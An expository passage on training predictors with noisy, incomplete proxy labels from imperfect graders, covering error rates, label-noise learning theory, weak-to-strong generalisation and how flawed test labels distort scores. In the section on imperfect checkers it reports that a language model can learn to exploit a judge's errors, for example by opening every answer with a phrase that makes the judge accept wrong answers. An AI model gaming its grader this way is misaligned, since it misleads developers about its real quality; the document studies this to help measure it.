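# Training predictors on noisy, incomplete labels from imperfect graders, and what it does to measured generalisation

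## Proxy labels, graders and measured generalisation

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to labelled examples so that it can label unlabelled ones. A label is whatever a person, program or instrument recorded, such as a moderator's opinion of a comment or the result of running a test suite on a piece of code. Textbook accounts treat labels as true, but in practice they can be wrong or missing for some kinds of case, and a dataset can combine labels that mean different things. Developers train the predictor on these labels and usually test it on more from the same source, so it is uncertain how much of the truth the predictor has learned and how far its test score can be trusted.

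Suppose a company has 1,000 answers to technical questions and wants a predictor that separates right answers from wrong ones. It hires an engineer to grade them. She skips the 100 hardest, which would each take an hour to check. She rates another 150 from 1 to 5 instead of judging them right or wrong. She marks the remaining 750 as right or wrong, and 75 of those labels (10%) are mistaken.

The engineer is a *grader*, meaning anything that assigns a label or score, whether a person, a program, a model or an instrument. Her marks are *proxy labels*, which the company uses in place of the true labels it wants the predictor to learn. Statisticians use the term in much the same way. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) considers an unobserved true label and several error-prone proxies for it, which may come from human annotators, machine learning models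 or large language models. Even a perfectly accurate record can be a poor label if it measures something other than what the predictor is meant to learn. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem in predictors that support decisions about people, where a hospital wants to predict medical need but has records of the cost of care, and a court wants to predict reoffending but has records of re-arrest.

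To find out how good the engineer's marks are, the company needs more reliable labels to compare them with. Two senior colleagues might rework 100 of the answers from scratch and discuss each one until they agree. Their verdicts would be *reference labels*, meaning labels checked carefully enough to treat as true for measurement. Reference labels take a lot of work to produce, so there are usually few of them, and they can still be wrong.

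All of this assumes that a true label exists, as it does for most technical questions. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that in other tasks, two annotators may each judge consistently and still disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, without either making a mistake. The developer then has to decide whose judgement the predictor should learn before it makes sense to call any label an error.

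### Errors, gaps and mixed measurement types

The engineer's marks have three defects, and each does its own kind of damage.

The overall error rate doesn't show how the grader's 75 mistakes divide between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Suppose 500 of the 750 answers are right and 250 are wrong, and she rejects 50 of the right ones and accepts 25 of the wrong ones. Her *false-negative rate*, the share of right answers she rejects, is then 10%, and so is her *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers she accepts. If she had made all 75 mistakes by rejecting right answers, the overall error rate would still be 10%, but the false-negative rate would be 15% and the false-positive rate zero. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives *J*, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. In the first case, a right answer has a 90% chance of passing and a wrong one has a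 10% chance, and the difference of 80 percentage points is the signal that remains for a predictor to learn from. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0.

The 100 skipped answers are a gap in *coverage*, the share and kinds of cases that receive a label. Her coverage is 90%, but she skipped the hardest answers, so the marked ones are easier than the full set and a test drawn from them leaves out the hardest cases. If the predictor gets 85% of the marked answers right and would get only 50% of the skipped ones, its accuracy over all 1,000 is 81.5%, and the company could not detect the shortfall from its data. Guerdan and colleagues describe settings where the decision itself causes such gaps. A court observes re-arrest only among the defendants it releases on bail, and some child-welfare outcomes come to light only in cases an agency chose to investigate. They call the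 labels in these settings *selective labels*.

A label's *measurement type* is the procedure and scale that produced it, and the 150 ratings introduce a second type. To pool them with the verdicts, the company must choose a cut-off, and no cut-off is quite right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives a typical scale in which 3 means acceptable but nothing special, 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. This scale combines correctness and clarity in one number, so a correct answer that nobody can follow might get a 2, as might a clear answer with an error in it.

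Pairwise choices, in which a person picks the better of two answers, are another type of label. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is better only relative to the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Laboratories have the same difficulty when they run different assays on one compound and record the results in one column under one name. Even if every entry is accurate for its own assay, the pooled column can mislead a predictor.

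### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The harm that grading errors do depends more on what they correlate with than on how common they are. Let *x* be a case, *y* its true label and *ỹ* the label the grader gives. Errors are *random* if, given the true label, their probability doesn't depend on the case: P(ỹ | x, y) = P(ỹ | y). For example, the engineer sometimes clicks "wrong" when she means to click "right", and is as likely to do so on a question about databases as on one about networks. The two error rates can differ, so a grader who rejects right answers more often than she accepts wrong ones may still be making only random errors.

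An error is *systematic* when it depends on features of the case. The engineer might mark a correct answer wrong whenever it uses a notation she does not know. A predictor can see the notation too, so it can learn to reproduce her mistake.

Research on label noise makes the same distinction under other names. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) separates instance-independent from instance-dependent noise and observes that most methods for handling noise assume the instance-independent kind, because instance-dependent noise is harder to model. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) divides instance-independent noise into symmetric noise, where every label has the same flip probability, and class-conditional noise, where the flip probability depends on the true class. This report counts both as random error.

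Chew and colleagues split a human grader's error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and momentary lapses from fatigue or distraction. Lapses produce nearly random error. Errors that follow difficulty are systematic, because difficulty is a property of the case. Stable tendencies can produce either kind of error. A generally careless annotator who receives a random sample of the cases adds something like random error to the pooled dataset, but one who lacks medical knowledge will make mistakes on the medical claims in particular.

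Some systematic errors are also *exploitable*, meaning that they favour the learner and the learner can cause them through its own output. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe language-model judges that accept wrong answers if they open with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". For a predictor that only sorts existing answers, this error is one more regularity in the labels. But a language model rewarded for writing answers can start every answer with the phrase, which makes the error more common as training goes on. The error with unfamiliar notation, by contrast, lowers the learner's marks, so the most the learner can do is avoid that notation.

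### What a held-out score measures

The company might split the 900 marked answers into a *training set* of 600, a *validation set* of 100 and a *test set* of 200. The developer fits the predictor's parameters to the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions and decide when to stop training, and keeps the test set for a final measurement. A large enough predictor can memorise 600 labels, which makes its score on the training set nearly worthless as evidence, but it cannot have memorised test labels it never received. If it scores 85% on the 200 test answers, it has presumably found some regularity that extends beyond the training set, and the developer infers that it will do about as well on new answers from the same source. Doing well on new cases is called generalisation.

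The inference requires that the test cases resemble the cases in use, which depends on how the developer splits the data, that there is no *leakage*, and that the test labels are true. Leakage is any route by which the predictor gets information about the test answers that it would not have in use, such as a near-copy of a test answer in the training set. *Measured generalisation* is the predictor's score on held-out cases according to the available test labels. *True generalisation* is the score it would get on the intended population with true labels. More data of the same kind does not close the gap between them. With 200 test answers, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. With 20,000 answers, the standard error would fall to about a quarter of a point, but the engineer would have marked the new answers the same way as the old ones.

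Labels can be flawed in training, in testing or in both, which gives four combinations. "Clean" means true labels or, failing those, reference labels.

| | Clean test labels | Proxy test labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean training labels** | How well does this method learn the task when the labels are sound? | How far does a flawed test misstate the score of a predictor that learned from the truth? |
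| **Proxy training labels** | How much of the truth does a predictor learn from flawed labels? | How well does the predictor anticipate the grader's marks on new cases? |

Comparing the two rows under clean test labels isolates the damage to learning, and comparing the two columns for one predictor isolates the damage to measurement. Developers commonly train and test on the same grader's labels, and the resulting score measures agreement with the grader. How closely that agreement tracks the truth depends on the grader's errors. If the engineer's mistakes are random, no predictor can foresee them, and their effect on the score can be worked out from theory. If her mistakes follow habits that a predictor can learn, a predictor that always gave the true verdict would score 90% on her labels, while one that copied her habits perfectly would score 100%. A developer who also used her labels for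 validation would therefore choose the predictor that reproduces her mistakes over the one that is always correct.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that strong held-out performance against a proxy is not enough to claim valid predictions of the target. They also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what worries remain. Those worries are about the labels, so a better predictor will not remove them.

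Lambert draws a related distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, and a held-out test reveals the problem because both scores measure the same task. An over-optimised model improves at the proxy, even on new cases, but the proxy diverges from the goal. A held-out test with the same proxy labels shows the improvement but not the divergence.

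### How labels train a language model

The labels discussed so far train a predictor directly, but language models often learn from labels indirectly, through a *reward model*. This is a predictor trained on preferences or ratings, whose output is then used to train another model. In the usual method, as Lambert describes it, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a single score, *r*, and training adjusts the model so that the probability of the recorded choice, σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), becomes high across the dataset. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The language model then writes answers to new prompts,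 the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. A habit of the human graders can therefore pass into the reward model and then into the language model, even though no human has graded the language model's new answers.

A *checker* is an automated grader that returns pass or fail instead of a learned score. For a mathematics problem, it might extract the final answer from a marked box and compare it with the answer key. For code, it runs unit tests and typically gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise, though some set-ups award partial credit. In training, the model writes several answers to each question, the algorithm makes the passing answers more likely, and the process repeats with the same questions. The checker therefore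 creates the labels during training, and its mistakes depend on what the model has learned to write. Cai and colleagues describe rule-based checkers that reject right answers written in an equivalent algebraic form or placed inside explanatory text, and judging models that accept wrong answers. People disagree about how much these errors matter. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimisation in domains with verifiable answers, while Cai and colleagues hold that false positives reward "hackable patterns" and inflate the measured return.

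### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of study address these questions, and they can establish different things. Mathematical results show exactly what an assumed pattern of error implies for learning and scoring, but they apply to a real grader only to the extent that its errors fit that pattern. In label-corruption experiments, researchers deliberately corrupt some labels in a dataset they trust, so they can measure every cell of the table. The errors they introduce may be unrealistic, however, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that a synthetic test built on the wrong model of error can leave researchers overconfident. Experiments in which a weaker model labels data for a stronger one use an actual grader's errors and still have true labels for comparison. In reinforcement learning experiments with imperfect checkers, the model can also learn to exploit the checker's errors.

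Other studies start from data that people already use. Researchers can check whether predictors do worse on the cases that graders left unlabelled. They can also compare repeated measurements of the same thing, which requires no reference labels. The disagreement between two laboratories, or between one annotator's marks in March and in May, indicates how closely any predictor could match either, although an error common to both measurements stays hidden. Researchers can keep the learning method fixed and change how they divide the data, to learn how much of a score depended on test cases that resembled the training cases. Audits compare an answer key or a checker in actual use with reference labels. They provide the error rates of real graders, which researchers have to assume in theoretical work, but they cannot show how those errors affected the models trained on them without a further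 training run.

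## Theory of learning from wrong labels

Given enough labels, a learner can find the true rule even when many are wrong, provided the errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved this for the simplest case, in which the grader flips each label with the same probability. Later work relaxes that assumption, but its guarantees are weaker or need more outside information.

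### Equal error rates

Angluin and Laird's example is a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers by sight. During her training, officers search every traveller, so she learns who was smuggling. She has a list of *N* candidate rules, one of which is correct. If the searches are always right, she can strike out every rule that conflicts with a search result. After about (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ) travellers, the chance that a rule with an error rate above ε is still on her list is less than δ. This method does not work when labels can be wrong, because a single wrong label can make her strike out the correct rule.

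Angluin and Laird's remedy is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose each label is wrong with probability *e*, and a candidate rule is wrong on a share *d* of travellers. The rule and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement rate = *d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e* = *e* + *d*(1 − 2*e*)

The correct rule has a *d* of 0 and disagrees with a share *e* of the labels. As long as *e* is below one half, every other rule disagrees with more of them, so with unlimited labels the official would always pick the correct rule. With limited labels, she has to detect the difference despite sampling noise. If 10% of labels are wrong, a rule that errs on 5% of travellers disagrees with 14% of labels, against 10% for the correct rule. If 40% are wrong, it disagrees with 41%, against 40% for the correct rule.

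The factor 1 − 2*e* is the J of a grader whose two error rates are equal. According to Angluin and Laird's proof, the following number of labels is enough:

*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2*e*)²)

For a million candidate rules, a tolerance ε of 5% and 99% confidence, this comes to about 24,000 labels when 10% are wrong, 380,000 when 40% are wrong and 38 million when 49% are wrong. These numbers are upper bounds, and Laird found a tighter one that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result to infinite families of rules and proves that the number of labels has to grow roughly as 1/J², so halving J requires about four times as many labels. At an error rate of exactly one half, J is zero and no number of labels is enough.

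The official doesn't have to know *e* in advance. Since the correct rule is on her list, the lowest disagreement rate of any rule approaches *e* as labels accumulate. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guessed upper bound of 1/4 on *e*. As long as no rule has a disagreement rate comfortably below the bound, the procedure raises it to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on towards one half. If the correct rule were missing from the list, the lowest disagreement rate would reflect both the grader's mistakes and the errors of the best available rule, and the official could not separate them.

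Even with enough labels, a computer may not be able to find the best rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large problems, even when each rule is a list of features that must all be present. For a broader family, in which a rule is a set of short conditions that must all hold, they avoid this search by testing each condition separately. If a condition belongs to the true rule, every case that fails it is truly negative, so any positive labels among those cases are mistakes, which occur at rate *e*. If the cases that fail a condition are labelled positive at a much higher rate than *e*, the condition does not belong in the rule.

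### Unequal error rates

A grader may accept wrong answers more often than she rejects right ones. Let *a* be her false-positive rate, *b* her false-negative rate, and *p* the true probability that an answer is right, given the features the predictor can see. Even if every answer is definitely right or wrong, *p* can lie between 0 and 1, because the features may not show which it is. For example, *p* is 0.4 if 40% of the answers that look alike to the predictor are right.

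A proxy label is positive if the case is positive and the grader accepts it, which has probability *p*(1 − *b*), or if the case is negative and she accepts it by mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Adding these gives the probability of a positive proxy label:

*p̃* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + J*p*

A predictor trained on unlimited proxy labels learns *p̃* instead of *p*. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, so J is 0.6. A case with a true probability of 0.4 gets a *p̃* of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the predictor calls it positive, although it is more likely negative. A case with a true probability of 0.5 gets a *p̃* of 0.6, so 0.6 is the right threshold. At 0.5, the predictor gives the less likely label to every case with a true probability between 1/3 and 1/2, and more labels from the same grader will not correct this.

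In general the right threshold is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, which equals 0.5 when the two rates are equal. A threshold of 0.5 also works when the features determine every true label and both error rates are below one half. With the rates above, cases that are certainly negative get 0.3 and cases that are certainly positive get 0.9, so 0.5 still separates them. If the false-positive rate were 0.6, even the certain negatives would get 0.6, and the predictor would label every case positive. In all these examples J is above zero, so *p̃* rises with *p* and the cases stay in the same order. A developer who only wants to rank cases can therefore ignore the threshold.

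*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows that a developer can get the same result by weighting mistakes during training. In the example, mistakes on cases labelled positive would get a weight of 0.4 and those on cases labelled negative would get 0.6, because this grader's positive labels are less trustworthy. The weighted error on proxy labels then equals the true error rate times J/2, plus a constant, so the same predictor minimises both.

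### Corrected losses

Natarajan and colleagues' other method changes the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Write ℓ₊ for the loss of a given prediction if the label is positive and ℓ₋ for its loss if the label is negative. Training on proxy labels would normally use these as they stand. The corrected losses are:

corrected loss for a positive label = [(1 − *a*)ℓ₊ − *b*ℓ₋] / J

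corrected loss for a negative label = [(1 − *b*)ℓ₋ − *a*ℓ₊] / J

The corrected losses work because their expected value equals the loss under the true label. If a case is truly positive, the grader labels it positive with probability 1 − *b* and negative with probability *b*. When the two corrected losses are weighted by these probabilities and added, the ℓ₋ terms cancel and the ℓ₊ terms sum to [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*]ℓ₊ / J. The bracket equals 1 − *a* − *b*, which is J, so the expected loss is ℓ₊. The same steps give ℓ₋ for a truly negative case.

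Suppose the proxy label has a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the predictor calls a case positive, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The corrected loss is −0.17 if the proxy label is positive and 1.5 if it is negative. If the case is truly positive, the average is 0.9 × (−0.17) + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0. If it is truly negative, the average is 0.3 × (−0.17) + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1. Both averages match the loss under the true label, although the corrected loss for any single proxy label does not.

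The correction achieves this accuracy but increases the variance. The two corrected losses differ by (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/J, so the variance for a truly positive case is *b*(1 − *b*)(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)²/J². If both error rates rise from 10% to 45%, J falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the variance grows about 176-fold, so the developer needs about 176 times as many labels to estimate the loss as precisely. Natarajan and colleagues prove a guarantee whose error term, like the standard deviation here, scales with 1/J.

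Their experiments, which flipped labels at random and scored the results on true labels, show how much this matters for small datasets. On heart-disease data with 270 cases, a predictor trained with the corrected logistic loss was 83% accurate when 20% of the labels were wrong and 57% accurate when 40% were wrong. Always guessing the more common class would have been about 56% accurate. Going from 20% to 40% wrong labels lowers J from 0.6 to 0.2, so by the 1/J² rule the predictor needs nine times as many labels.

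With the logistic loss, the standard choice for probabilities, the corrected loss on a single example has no lower limit. A model flexible enough to memorise its training labels could therefore keep lowering this loss without learning anything about new cases. The guarantee holds only when there are enough labels for the model's flexibility.

The correction also needs the right error rates, because *a* and *b* appear in the formulas. A developer who believed that both rates were 0.2 would have the right J but would leave the threshold unchanged, and the predictor would still misclassify the cases between 1/3 and 1/2. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by cross-validation on noisy labels, and when they deliberately misstated the rates, accuracy usually fell only a little. Cross-validation is not a general solution, because with unlimited data the predictor that agrees most often with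 proxy labels is the one with the uncorrected threshold.

A developer can in principle estimate the error rates from the proxy labels if some cases are certain. A case that is surely negative has a *p̃* of *a*, and one that is surely positive has a *p̃* of 1 − *b*, so the lowest and highest values of *p̃* give both rates. She has to assume that such cases exist and that the error rates are the same for all cases. Otherwise she needs reference labels to measure the rates. The correction has the same requirement when Cai and colleagues apply it to checkers' verdicts in reinforcement learning.

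### Errors that depend on the case

The formulas above fail when the grader's error rates vary with the features of the case. Angluin and Laird give an example in which 10% of cases are of type A and 90% are of type B, and every case is truly positive. The grader mislabels 60% of type A and 48% of type B, so the correct rule, "everything is positive", disagrees with 49.2% of her labels. The wrong rule, "only type B is positive", disagrees with 40% of the labels on type A and 48% on type B, or 47.2% overall. A learner that minimises disagreements will choose the wrong rule, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

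If the features determine the true label in every case and the grader errs less than half the time on each type of case, the most frequent label for each type is the true one, so unlimited data is still enough to learn the true labels. We cannot tell from proxy labels alone whether both conditions hold.

Suppose a grader passes 80% of answers about databases and 40% of answers about networks, and the predictor sees only the topic. One explanation is that she makes no mistakes, and 40% of the network answers are right. Another is that 80% of the answers on both topics are right, but she rejects half of the right answers about networks because she doesn't know the subject. Both explanations would produce the same pass rates on each topic. The best predictor would reject network answers under the first explanation and accept them under the second. Any learning method receives the same data either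 way and returns the same predictor, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

Neither more labels from this grader nor more detailed features can show whether her labels are the truth or a mixture of truth and habit, because both explanations would still fit the data. A little outside information can settle the question. If experts regraded 50 of the network answers, they would find about 20 right ones if her labels are the truth and about 40 if they are a mixture. Known error rates that applied equally to both topics would also be enough, as would a sound reason to think that the topics have equal shares of right answers.

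Learners can tolerate far fewer errors when the errors can follow any pattern. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li about an adversary who controls a share of the examples and may choose both the cases and their labels. If that share reaches ε, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε. Someone who wants a predictor that is wrong at most 5% of the time can tolerate random errors in 40% of the labels, given enough labels, but cannot tolerate an adversary who controls 5% of the examples.

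### A student that cannot fit its teacher's errors

When one model labels the training data for another, researchers call the first the *teacher* and the second the *student*. The teacher usually gives a case the same label every time, so its errors are systematic. Experiments have found strong students that outperform the weaker teachers that labelled their data, even though the previous argument seems to imply that a student can do no better than copy systematic errors. Two theories from 2024 explain how this can happen. Each makes an assumption about the student, which provides the missing outside information.

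Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider students that predict a number, with error measured as the mean squared difference. The student starts with a fixed way of representing the data, which it acquired in earlier training, and fits a simple function on top of it, such as a weighted sum. Their theorem is:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

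The *misfit* is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels after training. The guaranteed improvement grows with the misfit.

For example, suppose the true score of every answer is 5, and a teacher gives 6 to short answers and 8 to long ones, with equal numbers of each. The student can only give every answer the same score, and the best fit to the teacher's labels is 7. The teacher's error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5, the student's error is 2² = 4, and the misfit is 1. The student loses the teacher's bias towards long answers because a constant score can't represent it, but keeps the teacher's average overshoot of 2 points, which a constant score can represent.

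The proof treats each predictor as a point and the mean squared difference between two predictors as their squared distance. Training moves the student to the point closest to the teacher among those it can reach. Charikar and colleagues assume that the truth is also reachable and that the reachable set is convex, meaning any blend of two reachable predictors is reachable. A small step from the student towards the truth therefore stays inside the set, and it cannot bring the student closer to the teacher because the student is already at the closest point. The angle at the student between the directions to the teacher and the truth must then be at least 90 degrees. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

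Under the theorem, a student that can fit all of the teacher's errors gets no improvement. If the student in the example could score short and long answers separately, it would give them 6 and 8. Its misfit would then be zero, and its error would be 5, the same as the teacher's.

The assumption that the student can represent the truth matters just as much. A student can also fit its teacher badly because it is too crude to represent what the teacher got right. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one in a simulation, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened without a deliberate swap when they cut the pretraining data. The larger student network then learned a poorer representation than its smaller teacher and performed worse. A developer can measure misfit without any true labels, but cannot tell from its size whether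 the student has gained or lost accuracy.

A second theorem covers the case where the student can match the truth closely but not exactly and the number of labels is finite, but it adds error terms. The terms that depend on the number of labels, *n*, shrink only as the fourth root of 1/*n*, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. These terms were not negligible in practice. In tests on molecular properties such as solubility, Charikar and colleagues labelled training data with eight small teachers and ranked the teachers by their error minus the misfit. On two of three datasets, the teacher with the lowest value produced the best student. But on the solubility data the lowest value was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and that teacher's student had an actual error of 1.39. The ranking also requires some true labels to measure each teacher's error.

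The theorems do not cover classification. They also do not cover neural networks in which all the weights are trained, because the set of functions such a network can represent is generally not convex. In simulations with some non-convex sets, Charikar and colleagues still found that the gain roughly matched the misfit. They expect a similar result for classification, but think it would need extra terms in the training objective.

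### A student that treats similar cases alike

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) deals with classification directly and allows the teacher to leave some cases unlabelled. It aims to explain how a student can correct the teacher's wrong labels and also do well on cases the teacher skipped.

The engineer rejects correct answers in unfamiliar notation, but for most of them the data also contain the same solution in familiar notation, which she marks right. A student that gives both versions the same verdict cannot match both of her marks. As long as her correct marks outnumber her mistakes, the student fits her labels best by marking both versions right.

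The formal version starts from a simple identity. Let α be the teacher's error rate, *D* the share of cases on which student and teacher disagree, and *k* the share of the teacher's errors that the student corrects. With two classes:

student's error = *D* + α(1 − 2*k*)

The student therefore beats the teacher exactly when more than half of their disagreements are corrections. The theorem guarantees a minimum value of *k* under two assumptions, robustness and expansion. *Robustness* means that the student gives the same label to a case and its neighbours, which might be paraphrases of one text. *Expansion* means that wrongly labelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Precisely, any large enough set that makes up a share *s* of the correctly labelled cases must have neighbours that make up more than a share *cs* of the wrongly labelled ones. The constant *c* measures how well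 connected the two groups are.

If the student also agrees with the teacher often enough, it must be right on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled cases. By expansion and robustness, it then corrects at least 3*c*/4 of the teacher's errors, and a perfectly robust student has an error rate of at most *D* + α(1 − 3*c*/2). For example, if the teacher is wrong on 20% of cases (α = 0.2), the student disagrees with the teacher on 15% (*D* = 0.15) and *c* is 0.8, the student corrects at least 60% of the teacher's errors and has an error rate of at most 11%. If the student is not robust on some cases, the theorem adds a term to the bound proportional to their share. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that agree with most neighbours instead of all of them, which is more realistic but requires a stricter form of expansion.

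A second theorem bounds the student's error on the unlabelled cases, assuming that these cases have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. For a perfectly robust student and the best possible connections (*c* = 1), the bound is (*D* − α)/(1 − 2α), which is Angluin and Laird's formula for the disagreement rate, solved for the error rate of the rule. The teacher's errors are still systematic, but they are spread so evenly among the neighbours of the unlabelled cases that they do no more harm there than random errors would.

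Both assumptions can fail for an ordinary student. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on those two. It would then reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and have no basis for classifying reviews with neither word. It also isn't robust, because replacing "incredible" with "superb" changes its answer. Penalising large weights during training might make it use other words too.

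Lang and colleagues then used a similar keyword teacher on real film reviews. They trained the student on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a pretrained language model that represent a text's meaning, and recorded its worst result over five training runs. Among the labelled reviews, the teacher was wrong on 11% of the truly negative ones and the student on 4%. On the truly positive ones, the teacher was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%, so there was no correction. The measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, and the theorem's bounds of 5% and 37% correctly separated the class with correction from the class without it. On reviews the teacher had skipped, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, much better than guessing.

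This support is limited, since it comes from one task and one kind of student. Finding the set of cases with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues searched for it with a heuristic. If the heuristic missed a worse set, the true bounds are weaker than the ones they report. Their measurements also relied on true labels to identify the teacher's errors.

In both theories, the student improves on its teacher because something stops it from reproducing the teacher's errors but still lets it learn the correct labels. More capability can help or hurt. A better representation may make the correct labels learnable and place a text closer to its paraphrases, but a student flexible enough to model the teacher's error patterns can copy them, and more labels from the same teacher make it copy them more exactly.

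## Theory of scoring against wrong labels

Errors in test labels distort a predictor's score even if it was trained well. If the errors are independent of the predictor's mistakes, they bring scores closer together, but better predictors still score higher. But a predictor that makes the same mistakes as the grader gets a higher score for them, and can outscore a predictor that is right more often.

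### Independent errors

Suppose each case has two possible labels. Let *A* be the predictor's true accuracy and *e* the share of test labels that are wrong, and assume that a label is as likely to be wrong when the predictor is right as when it is mistaken. The predictor matches the test label when both are right or both are wrong, so its score is one minus Angluin and Laird's disagreement rate:

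measured accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + *A*(1 − 2*e*)

If the true accuracy is 0.95 and 10% of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A perfect predictor would score 0.90 on the same test, and a coin toss would score 0.50, as it would on true labels.

The factor 1 − 2*e* is J for a grader with equal error rates, so each extra point of true accuracy adds only J points to the score. With 10% wrong labels, models with true accuracies of 95% and 92% score 86% and 83.6%, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4. The better model still scores higher, but the developer needs more test cases to detect the difference. If she scores both models on the same cases, the number needed grows roughly as 1/J², to 1.6 times as many with 10% wrong labels and 25 times as many with 40%.

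Many evaluations of language models have no answer key. A judge, usually another language model, marks each answer right or wrong, and the model's score is the share of answers that pass. The formula for the probability of a positive proxy label applies here too, with the model's accuracy in place of the true probability:

measured accuracy = false-positive rate + J × *A*

When both error rates equal *e*, this reduces to *e* + *A*(1 − 2*e*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, for which J is 0.6. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The judge overrates models with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates those above it. It still ranks the models correctly, as long as its error rates are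 the same for all of them.

### Shared errors

Predictors often find the same cases hard as their graders do, or learn from the same grader whose labels they face in the test. Let *s* be the share of all cases on which the predictor and the test label are both wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − *A* − *s*) + (*e* − *s*) of cases. With two labels, therefore:

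measured accuracy = *A* − *e* + 2*s*

This holds for any pattern of errors. If the errors are independent, *s* is (1 − *A*)*e* and the earlier formula returns. Now compare the 95% model, whose mistakes are independent of the grader's, with a 92% model that errs only where the grader errs too. Out of 1,000 test cases, the expected counts are:

| | 95% model | 92% model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, label right | 855 | 900 |
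| Model right, label wrong | 95 | 20 |
| Model wrong, label right | 45 | 0 |
| Model wrong, label wrong | 5 | 80 |
| **Measured accuracy** | **86%** | **98%** |

The worse model leads by 12 points. It would still lead if more than a quarter of its mistakes coincided with wrong labels. At exactly a quarter, *s* would be 0.02 and the 92% model would tie with the better one at 86%.

A high score can reveal errors shared by the predictor and the grader. Without shared errors, a predictor's expected score is at most 1 − *e*, so a developer who knows that 10% of her test labels are wrong should distrust a score of 98%, because either the predictor has learned the grader's habits or there is leakage.

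*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the ranking can reverse completely. The proof uses a two-class judge and a set of models that are right wherever the judge is right, and on some further cases. The judge then shares every mistake these models make, so *s* is 1 − *A* and the measured accuracy is 2 − *e* − *A*, which falls as *A* rises. If the judge is right on 80% of cases, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 95%, one with 95% scores 85%, and a perfect model scores 80%.

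Real models do not fit this pattern exactly, but Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that the better of two classifiers is mostly better case by case. They also scored ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, and its labels scrambled the ranking without fully reversing it.

A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. If the judge and experts agree on a share *r* of each model's answers, a model's score can be wrong by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Two models are certain to appear in the right order only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions the judge would have to agree with experts on more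 than 99% of answers to guarantee their order.

### Networks that memorise wrong labels

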